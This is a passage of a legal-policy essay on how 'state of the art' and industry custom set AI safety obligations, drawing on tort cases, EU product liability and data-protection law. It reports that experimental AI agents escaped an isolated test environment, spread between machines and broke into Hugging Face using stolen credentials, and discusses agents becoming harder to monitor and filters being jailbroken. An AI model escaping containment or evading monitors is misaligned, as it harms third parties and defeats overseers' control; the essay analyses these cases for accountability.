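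The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face and another, Astra, possibly reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Both companies have recently accepted delays to improve safety. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. A company that wanted only to match its weakest rival would not have paused. But OpenAI acted after a serious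 incident, and each company can end its pause when it chooses.

### What competitor clauses do to best practice

Best practice under the Code depends on what providers accept as best, which may differ from what they do. If a company weakens a filter because its rival has none, it may still accept that the stronger filter is best, in which case best practice has not changed.

For models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers protect their models roughly to SL4 on RAND's scale, above the SL3 in the Code's early drafts. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. The AI Office could cite the recommendation as evidence of what Anthropic accepts as best. Anthropic could answer that it was describing what all developers should do together, not what is best for one company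 acting alone. The Code's definition does not specify whether a practice must be accepted as best for developers acting together or for one acting alone.

Regulators will often infer what companies accept from what they do, which makes competitor clauses more dangerous. Suppose three developers each block 99% of attacks and have a clause like OpenAI's, and a fourth releases a model that blocks 70%. If the clauses' conditions are met, all three may drop to, say, 75%. If they do, an official who surveys the industry a year later will find that no company blocks more than 75%, and the companies' lawyers can call that best practice.

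An upward clause like Anthropic's could have the opposite effect, but the evidence it requires is harder to get. Anyone with a few hundred dollars may be able to show that a rival's public model is badly protected. A company can't show that a rival has a better safeguard, and that copying it would cost no more, without knowing how the safeguard works and what it costs, and the rival has good reason to keep both secret. Companies with both kinds of clause would therefore find reasons to relax their safeguards more easily than reasons to improve them.

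Companies are less able to lower the Code's "state of the art" by weakening their own safeguards, because it also depends on research. If three companies weaken their filters, a published paper about a better filter still counts. California's law gives less protection because it requires each company to follow its own framework. If that framework allows weaker safeguards when rivals have none, a company that weakens its safeguards in those circumstances still complies with it.

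### The best available protection can get worse

A company can use the best safeguard available and still protect people less than it did a year earlier. Monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, is one example. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. The monitor works well only if those actions and that reasoning reveal what the agent is doing.

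In May 2026 UK AISI warned that this was likely to become less true without intervention. It then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release model tests. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. They weakened because the models themselves had changed, so no company had to remove a safeguard.

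Suppose an agent attempts 300 harmful actions in a million tasks, and the best monitor catches 95% of them, so 15 get through. Less of the next model's reasoning is visible, and the same monitor would catch only 80% of its harmful actions. Researchers improve the monitor to catch 85%. This advances the state of the art because the new monitor outperforms the old one on the new model, and a company that installs it fully meets a relative standard. Yet the monitor now misses 15% of harmful actions, up from 5% with the previous model.

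The public might be no worse off. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If the new agent attempts only 100 harmful actions in a million tasks, 15 still go undetected, the same number as before. But the number the company catches would fall from 285 to 85, so it could easily conclude from its records that harmful behaviour had dropped by 70%. It would need a different kind of test to discover that the number of undetected actions had not changed.

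Filters have the same problem with attackers. Anthropic promises to keep its filters robust but adds that it cannot make guarantees when attackers keep adapting. UK AISI's expert needed 7 hours to find the attack. If someone publishes it and the company does not fix the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes. The expert needed only minutes to break the earlier system because a publicly known method worked on it.

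Strong filters on the leading products may also delay misuse for only a limited time. UK AISI estimates that models anyone can download are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and people can cheaply remove their trained refusals and disable their filters. UK AISI still considers the delay useful because governments and companies can use those months to prepare. But a relative standard cannot measure whether the delay is long enough. The Code covers that in its separate requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

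### Company accounts and outside checks

Companies increasingly separate their legal compliance documents from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices "align" with California's law and the EU Code. It says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. In the new framework, OpenAI says it draws on international standards, NIST's guidance and METR's original proposal for safety policies. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy.

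The separation lets a company experiment in a voluntary policy without turning each idea into a legal promise. It also makes it harder to see how strong the industry's safeguards really are. If OpenAI's internal practices go beyond the law, they could be good evidence of best practice under the Code, but the document written for regulators may not describe them.

"Align" is also the company's own assessment. Anthropic's reports on its safety goals raise the same difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to attack its filters. The goal was to match or outdo all the participants in its *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. That would be impressive progress, but Anthropic chose the goal, the comparison and the method of judging it, and an outsider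 would need to see both sets of attacks to confirm the result.

Formal outside reviews do not always fill this gap. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company published every report on time without learning whether its filters work. The policy also provides for a deeper review of the risk reports by people with no financial interest in Anthropic, but requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust requests it. Since Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, its November announcement may not trigger that review.

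Outsiders have tested public models' resistance to jailbreaks more thoroughly than other safeguards, because anyone with an account can attack the models. They know much less about how companies protect model weights or monitor AI agents working inside the company. Those safeguards matter most if a model escapes or somebody steals it, and regulators still have to rely largely on what companies report about them.

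## Is following industry custom a defence in a negligence claim?

A company sued for negligence will often reply that it did what everyone else in the industry does. American and English courts usually accept this as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, though they give much more protection to doctors who follow customary practice. A lawsuit can reveal facts about safeguards that outsiders cannot test, because the claimant can usually make the company hand over internal records and question its engineers under oath. But the suit normally follows the harm, and the claimant has to persuade the court that the company should have acted differently.

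To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused them harm that the law compensates. Industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade ordinarily do, helps a court decide whether the defendant fell short. A developer that lacks a filter all its rivals use will struggle to justify the omission, while one that has the usual filter can argue that reasonable care requires no more. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats both compliance with custom and departure from it as evidence, but neither as decisive.

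### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. The government had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working radio. According to the study guide Casebriefs, four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm. The owners of the barges and the coal sued.

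In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug company liable for not equipping its tugs with suitable radios, even though doing so was not the general custom. The trial judge had thought that nearly all tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand agreed with the company that there was no such custom, since only one tug line supplied its boats with them. He reasoned that a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if the crew looked after it, and greatly protected barges strung out half a mile behind a tug. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

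Hand did not need to go that far, because some tugs already had radios. He could hold that their owners were right and the others too slack, without faulting the entire trade. Strictly, the case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, though courts have long applied its reasoning to negligence. The US Supreme Court had taken much the same view of custom in 1903, in a case about a railway worker who fell from an icy freight car.

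If courts treat AI safeguards like radios, one developer's use of a safeguard may be good evidence that others could have used it. But an AI developer can't buy a rival's secret filter the way a tug owner could buy a radio. The university's filter from the earlier example is more like the radio because anyone can read how it works. It stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, while the company's own filter stops 900. Someone harmed by a request that got past the company's filter could argue that a better one was available at the same cost, even if no company had installed it.

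That person would also have to show that the new filter would have prevented the harm. If it stops everything the old one stops, it would have stopped 90 of the 100 requests that got through, which is a strong argument on causation. The claim would be much weaker if the university had published its filter only a week earlier, since even a careful company needs time to test and install it.

### Hand's formula

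Fifteen years later Hand set out a way to decide which precautions a defendant should take. The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose with a cargo of flour in New York harbour in January 1944 while a tug's crew was adjusting mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water.

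In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner is at fault for omitting the precaution if

B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that crews constantly moved barges around a busy wartime harbour and might do so carelessly, so the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

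Suppose an AI company tests agents that can carry out cyberattacks. A team that watches the tests around the clock and can cut the connection would cost $5 million a year. If an agent escaped, it would cause $400 million of damage to other people. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the team lowers the yearly chance of an escape. The team is worth its cost if P is more than 1.25 percentage points, because 1.25% of $400 million is $5 million.

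The company's expert testifies that the team would have lowered the chance from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth only $2 million a year. The claimant's expert says the team would have lowered it from 4% to 1%, which is worth $12 million. They accept the same B and L but disagree about whether the company was negligent.

Past experience may not settle the disagreement. Suppose ten similar companies had run such tests without the team for five years and none had reported an escape. If the yearly chance of an escape at each company were 1%, the chance of no escapes in those fifty company-years would be about 61%. If it were 4%, the chance would still be about 13%. The record favours the company's expert, but not by enough to rule out the other estimate. It also covers only past models, and next year's may be better at escaping. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that statistics for estimating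 the probability are never available.

The difficulty grows with the size of the possible loss. If an escape could cost $1 trillion, the $5 million team would be worth paying for even if it lowered the yearly chance of an escape by only 1 in 200,000, a change too small for any test to detect. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest losses. Insurance may not cover these losses either. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a lawsuit by four nonprofit groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

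A court that cannot estimate the probability of harm (P) may look to custom, because it shows which precautions people who know the business have thought worth paying for. But if the other companies are also guessing, or have copied one another, their agreement is weak evidence of what care is reasonable.

### Why do courts defer to doctors?

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. John Bolam had broken bones in his hips in 1954 when doctors at an English hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy for depression without a muscle relaxant and with hardly any restraint. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs carried risks of their own. The jury found for the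 hospital.

The *Bolam* test protects a defendant more than ordinary custom does, because the defendant's practice need not be the most common one. Suppose three of the five leading AI developers consider the old filter inadequate and the other two still defend it. A company using the old filter could win under *Bolam* by showing that those two are a responsible body of opinion, whereas under Hand's approach the court would decide for itself whether the filter was adequate.

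The House of Lords limited the *Bolam* test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had serious trouble breathing, and the doctor who was called did not come. He suffered brain damage and later died. The hospital argued that the doctor would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and medical experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject expert opinion if it has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely. The boy's family lost the case.

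One of his examples involved solicitors for mortgage lenders in Hong Kong, who commonly paid over the loan in return for a promise that the borrower's solicitor would hand over the signed documents later. In one case the borrower's solicitor ran off with the money. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, held in 1984 that the lender's solicitors had been negligent, even though nearly all solicitors there followed the same practice, because the risk was obvious and they could have avoided it.

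If an English court applied the *Bolam* test to an AI company, the company would have to meet the same requirement. It might defend an older filter by showing that it had weighed the dangerous requests the filter missed against the legitimate biologists' requests that a stricter filter would have refused. Its defence would be much weaker if it had relaxed the filter only because a competitor had none, since the competitor's choice doesn't make the requests less dangerous.

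American courts also usually judge doctors by professional practice. The famous exception is the Washington Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Helling v. Carey*. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959, but they did not test her for glaucoma until 1968, when she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, because the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless.

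P was known in this case, but the judges did not do the arithmetic. If each test had cost $5 (an invented price), doctors would have spent $125,000 to find one young patient with glaucoma. Saving someone's sight might have been worth that, but the calculation should also have included the cost and worry of false alarms.

Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 by passing a statute that held health professionals to the skill, care and learning that others in their profession possess. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), however, the Washington Supreme Court held that the statute had not overturned *Helling*. Lawmakers had changed "practiced" to "possessed" while drafting it, and doctors may possess the skill to do a test they seldom perform. Most other states have not followed *Helling*.

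AI developers have some claim to similar deference. Their work is highly technical, experts disagree about it, and a jury that knows the outcome may blame a choice that was reasonable at the time. A stronger safeguard can also do harm, for example by blocking legitimate medical questions.

But AI developers' custom lacks much of what makes doctors' custom trustworthy. Doctors train for years, need a licence and owe their first duty to the patient. Thousands of them work in separate hospitals, and many have no financial stake in which treatment becomes standard. AI developers need no licence, and a safeguard that becomes standard costs all of them money. The people they injure may never have used their products. Until developers have something like an independent profession, *The T. J. Hooper* is a better model for them than *Bolam*.

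### What "state of the art" means in product liability

A person injured by a product may not have to prove negligence. Under strict liability, which many American states apply to defective products, a seller can be liable even if it was careful. Sellers often respond that the product matched the state of the art when they sold it. They may mean either that nobody else made a safer product at the time or that it wasn't possible to make one.

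The Texas Supreme Court separated these meanings in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). In 1973, Samuel Bailey's boat hit a submerged stump and threw him into the water, then circled back and killed him with its propeller. His family argued that the boat, sold in 1971, was defective because it had no kill switch to stop the motor when the driver fell out. The seller showed that such switches were not yet available for ordinary boats, and the jury did not find a defect.

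The judges upheld the result. They distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which covers scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of using a device when the product was made. Under this approach, an AI company could not defend an old filter just by showing that its rivals used the same one. It would have to show that a better filter was not feasible. But the distinction is hard to apply when no company builds a safeguard, because a court may struggle to tell whether companies were unable to build it or did not try. A dissenting judge thought that a kill switch was so simple that its absence from the market reflected only the industry's custom.

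In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers who had developed diseases from asbestos sued its makers for failing to warn them. The makers argued that when they sold the products, nobody could have known of the danger to these workers, because doctors did not recognise it until the 1960s. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defence. It preferred to spread the cost of the injuries through the price of the products, and doubted that juries could reliably decide what science could have discovered decades earlier. The court also pointed out that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so an industry should not benefit from knowing less because it spent less.

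Two years later, the same court largely retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a woman whose teeth had turned grey because she had taken an antibiotic as a small child. The judges limited *Beshada* to its circumstances and held that a drug maker must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. But they required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available at the time, since the maker was in the best position to know. They also expected it to keep up with its field as an expert would.

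That allocation of proof would matter a great deal in AI cases, where most of the evidence is inside the companies. A developer would have to show when it first learned that its agents could break out of a test environment. A published attack on its filter would count against it even if none of its engineers had read the paper. (European product liability law has its own version of this defence.)

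### Custom in an industry of a few firms

Economists of law have tried to explain when custom deserves weight. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987) that custom is more reliable when the potential victims are the firm's customers, who can pay more for safety or go elsewhere. The usual level of care then tends to reflect what safety is worth to them. Strangers cannot bargain this way. In *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992), Richard Epstein defended custom between contracting parties and criticised Hand for overriding it in a case where the barge owners had hired the tugs.

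The argument gives AI developers some support when a business customer sues over a product whose safeguards the customer could have compared with those of other products. It gives them almost none when an AI agent attacks a company that never agreed to take part in a test, or when someone uses a model's advice to hurt the public.

The number of firms matters too. If one of five developers drops a safeguard that all of them used, only 80% still use it, which makes it weaker evidence of custom. But a claimant can examine five firms much more thoroughly than five hundred, and may find that one of them uses something better. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey (2024) warned in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that developers may substantially increase their exposure if they do not use industry-leading safety practices. The developer with the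 strongest safeguards therefore has less to fear from comparisons than the one with the weakest, and their lawyers would give them different advice.

Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers whether AI developers should receive the deference that doctors do. Choi thinks this deference suits essential services whose experts cannot agree on a uniform standard. Since AI was not yet essential, he favoured strict liability in the near term, followed by ordinary reasonable care where experts come to agree and a professional standard where they do not. More than a billion people now use AI, which probably weakens his argument that it is not essential, though use alone does not make a service essential.

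Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers strict liability. A negligence claimant generally has to identify a precaution the company should have taken. In Hand's tug case, that precaution was a radio, which already existed. But if nobody yet knows how to make a dangerous model safe, the company may have taken every known precaution and still caused the harm. Strict liability would make the company pay anyway, which gives it a reason to look for new safeguards or delay the model. But it could also discourage useful models, especially if their makers pay for the harm while other people receive most of the benefit.

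The nonprofit groups' lawsuit is an extreme example of this problem. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a complaint dated 12 November 2026. They allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their AI systems. If that is right, comparing the five companies would not help a court, because even the best of them would be unsafe. The groups are seeking a court order rather than damages for negligence, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

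### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI four days later over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a service there and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

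Attorney General Rob Bonta sets out the state's allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that three kinds of protection were missing or inadequate:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its public models have.
- The test environment had flaws that the agents could exploit.
- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

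Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable because, he says, OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and unpredictable. He adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such evidence could make P much easier to estimate, because it would show how often agents escape. To apply Hand's formula, a court would also need to know how often an escape causes serious damage.

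However, the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. In introducing his case, Bonta compares OpenAI with its own public assurances, internal policies and the safeguards on its released models, rather than arguing that Anthropic or Google tested its agents more safely. This makes sense for a claim about misleading statements, because a company that promises constant oversight and does not provide it has misled people whatever its rivals do. The state also avoids having to prove an industry custom before it has seen the other companies' records.

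Custom could still be relevant to the nuisance claim. California courts ask whether an interference with the public's rights is substantial and unreasonable, and they weigh the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. OpenAI could argue that its tests were useful because developers need to know what their models can do, and that other careful developers also remove safeguards to find out. The state could accept both points and reply that a model without safeguards needs a stronger test environment.

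In OpenAI's first public response to California's suit, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is not quite a defence of custom, because labs that share a problem may have taken very different precautions against it. If every lab has had trouble controlling its agents, the trouble may be hard to avoid, but a widely known problem is also easier to foresee, which would help the state.

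Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Xinhua reports that the changes include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. A claimant might cite these changes as proof that OpenAI could have taken the same precautions in June, but California's rules of evidence generally do not allow later safety improvements as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise delay them.

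The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the judge counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached, but the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

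The case is at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta explained the filing in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may test industry custom more directly. The complaint includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If those counts reach trial, OpenAI would have good reason to offer evidence of what other chatbot companies do, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

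## How have courts read "state of the art" in statutes and contracts?

Judges in a negligence claim can decide how much weight to give industry practice. They have less freedom when a statute or contract sets the benchmark, because they must interpret its wording. Courts have done this in cases about cars, personal data, online banking and wind turbines. Sometimes they held a firm to the most advanced knowledge anywhere, and sometimes only to what similar firms already used.

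### Knowledge that a producer could have reached

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers liable for damage from defective products even if they had taken care. Under its development risk defence, a producer escaped liability if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation.

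The United Kingdom worded the defence differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the UK to court, objecting that a firm could pass this test by taking its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into ordinary negligence.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the benchmark for the defence is the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, and not the safety practice of the producer's own industry. The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge, whatever it actually knew, provided the knowledge was accessible at the time. The UK still won because the Commission had to prove a clear conflict between the Act and the directive, and could not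 cite any British judgment that interpreted the Act as the Commission did.

The court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with a Manchurian one published in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it unreasonable to blame a European producer for missing the Manchurian study. Language is a weaker excuse now that software can translate a paper in seconds, but secrecy may still be a valid one. If an AI developer discovers that a certain kind of conversation makes models give dangerous instructions and tells nobody, a rival whose model has the same weakness could argue that the knowledge was inaccessible. Publishing even a short warning would largely defeat that argument.

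The defence also covers only dangers that nobody could have discovered, so it fails for a known danger even if nobody can prevent it. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags did. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known. AI developers know that users can jailbreak their models, so the defence would probably fail even for a particular jailbreak they had not foreseen.

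### What is possible and what is usual

On 24 April 2003 the two side airbags next to the driver of a BMW 330d went off without a crash. The driver said they went off when he hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that they injured his carotid artery, which led to a stroke. He sued the manufacturer. An expert reported that carmakers could surround a car with ultrasonic sensors to check whether it had touched something. The appeal court in Jena dismissed the claim, reasoning that such systems were elaborate, expensive and not state of the art.

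Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). It found the reasoning contradictory, because a technically possible measure cannot be beyond the state of science and technology. It suspected that the Jena judges had confused the state of the art with what carmakers usually did. It held that an industry's usual precautions can lag behind both the technology and what the law requires.

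When it markets a product, a manufacturer must consider every suitable safety measure that the latest science and technology make possible at the time. It need not adopt a safer design until that design is ready for series production. The measure must also be reasonable, given the danger, production costs, buyers' habits and the altered product's sales prospects. A threat to life justifies more expense than a threat to property. If no available design removes the risk, the manufacturer must weigh the danger against the product's benefits and may have to keep it off the market.

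The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether the car should have had ultrasonic sensors, because the Jena court had not established enough about their feasibility or cost.

The judgment uses almost the same German phrase as the strictest level in the Kalkar decision, but the phrase requires less here because a carmaker may sometimes sell a car with a risk it cannot remove.

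Under the requirement of readiness for series production, the university's filter from the earlier example would count as state of the art once somebody had shown that it could run reliably in a commercial service, even if no AI company had installed it. A successful laboratory test would not be enough.

The manufacturer also argued that it had not known of the danger. It received a research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults only in August 2000, about five months after the car's first registration. The Jena court accepted this argument, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that when a company received a report does not matter if the knowledge was already available. The company had also recalled the previous model in 1999 for the same kind of fault, and its mistaken belief that new software had fixed the fault did not make the danger undiscoverable. An AI company that patches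 a jailbreak and assumes the problem is solved could be in the same position.

An Austrian ruling on a car heater that posed a fire risk used nearly identical words about industry custom, according to *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung* (Spitzer, 2010). German sales law can be more lenient. In another 2009 case, a buyer complained that a diesel car's particulate filter made it less suitable for short trips. The Bundesgerichtshof found no defect, because the technology could not avoid the problem and other manufacturers' cars with such filters had it too. A buyer could expect only a car that matched comparable cars, even if the whole industry fell short of his expectations.

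### Software under the new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The new directive keeps the development risk defence but extends the relevant period. Under the old rules, the producer had to consider knowledge only up to the day it put the product into circulation. The new defence also refers to the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. This most naturally means that a company running a model on its own servers has to keep up with research for as long as it offers the model.

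However, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so the university's filter would not by itself make the company's defective. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a lack of updates needed to keep the software safe. The company would therefore need to respond to a newly published attack that gets past its filter, as it would under the Code.

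An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. A claimant might make the untested argument that Article 55 of the AI Act is a mandatory safety requirement, so outdated evaluations would trigger the presumption.

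The directive also leaves out many of the losses that worry AI regulators. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they do not use for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it to recover the cost of an attack by AI agents. Member states may keep rules that deny manufacturers the development risk defence, so in some countries a company could be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

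### Does a data breach prove poor security?

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires controllers, the organisations that decide how to use personal data, to take security measures appropriate to the risk. In choosing these measures, they must take into account the state of the art along with the cost, the nature of the processing and the danger to people. Articles 8 and 50(2) of the AI Act use similar wording.

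In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One of them claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice how to apply the GDPR.

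In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage the risk of a breach, which they cannot eliminate. But the court held that the controller, not the claimant, must prove that the security measures were appropriate, reasoning that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect. It also held that an attack by outsiders does not automatically excuse the controller from liability.

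National courts must first identify the risks and how likely and serious they are. They then examine whether the controller's measures suited those risks, considering the state of the art and the cost. The controller has some discretion, but the judge must examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and how well they worked in practice, not only what the controller intended. An expert's report may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent authority has recently reviewed the security. A favourable report does not automatically settle the case.

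In an opinion summarised by the Law Library, the Irish barristers' organisation, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella had advised the court that controllers need not do more than is reasonably possible but must keep re-examining and updating their measures. Such a duty would fit AI well, though an Advocate General's opinion is not binding.

If courts treated AI agents in the same way, an agent's escape would not prove that its test environment was inadequate. But the company would have to produce the environment's design, its alerts and a record of how staff responded to them, which would help claimants a great deal.

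Regulators can often apply Article 32 without identifying the most advanced security research. In October 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 attack that exposed the data of more than 400,000 people. The airline could have used measures such as multi-factor authentication and tighter limits on access. The regulator found that none involved excessive cost or technical barriers, and that some were available in the airline's existing Microsoft operating system. The AI Office may likewise find it easier to begin enforcement with a company that lacks an ordinary safeguard than with one whose filter is slightly less effective than the best available.

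### Two banks and two thefts

American law on bank transfers refers to general practice instead of the state of the art. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, a bank normally bears the loss if a thief orders a payment from a customer's account. The customer bears it if the bank and the customer had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith (Dorsey & Whitney, 2012).

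A judge decides whether a bank's procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes and circumstances, the other procedures the bank offered, and the procedures "in general use" by similar banks and customers. Under the rule's official comment, a procedure need not be the best available, but it should fail if it falls below prevailing standards of good banking practice.

In *Patco Construction Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit ruled that the security procedures of Ocean Bank, a community bank in Maine, were not commercially reasonable. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves who knew the answers to Patco's security questions made six withdrawals from the construction company's account, totalling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving Patco with a loss of about $345,000. The trial court had ruled for the bank, whose authentication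 technology fully complied with federal guidance, according to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012).

The First Circuit reversed that decision because of how the bank used the technology. The bank asked the security questions on almost every payment, which gave spying software on a customer's computer more chances to record the answers. Its system flagged all six withdrawals as unusually risky because their timing, value and location did not fit Patco's habits. But the bank let the payments through, and it did not notify business customers of such warnings, according to Justia's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). Inside Privacy's *First Circuit Finds Bank's Online Security Procedures Commercially Unreasonable* reports that the bank had also failed to adopt other common security measures. The law firm Morgan Lewis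 doubted that the ruling had raised the standard for banks by much.

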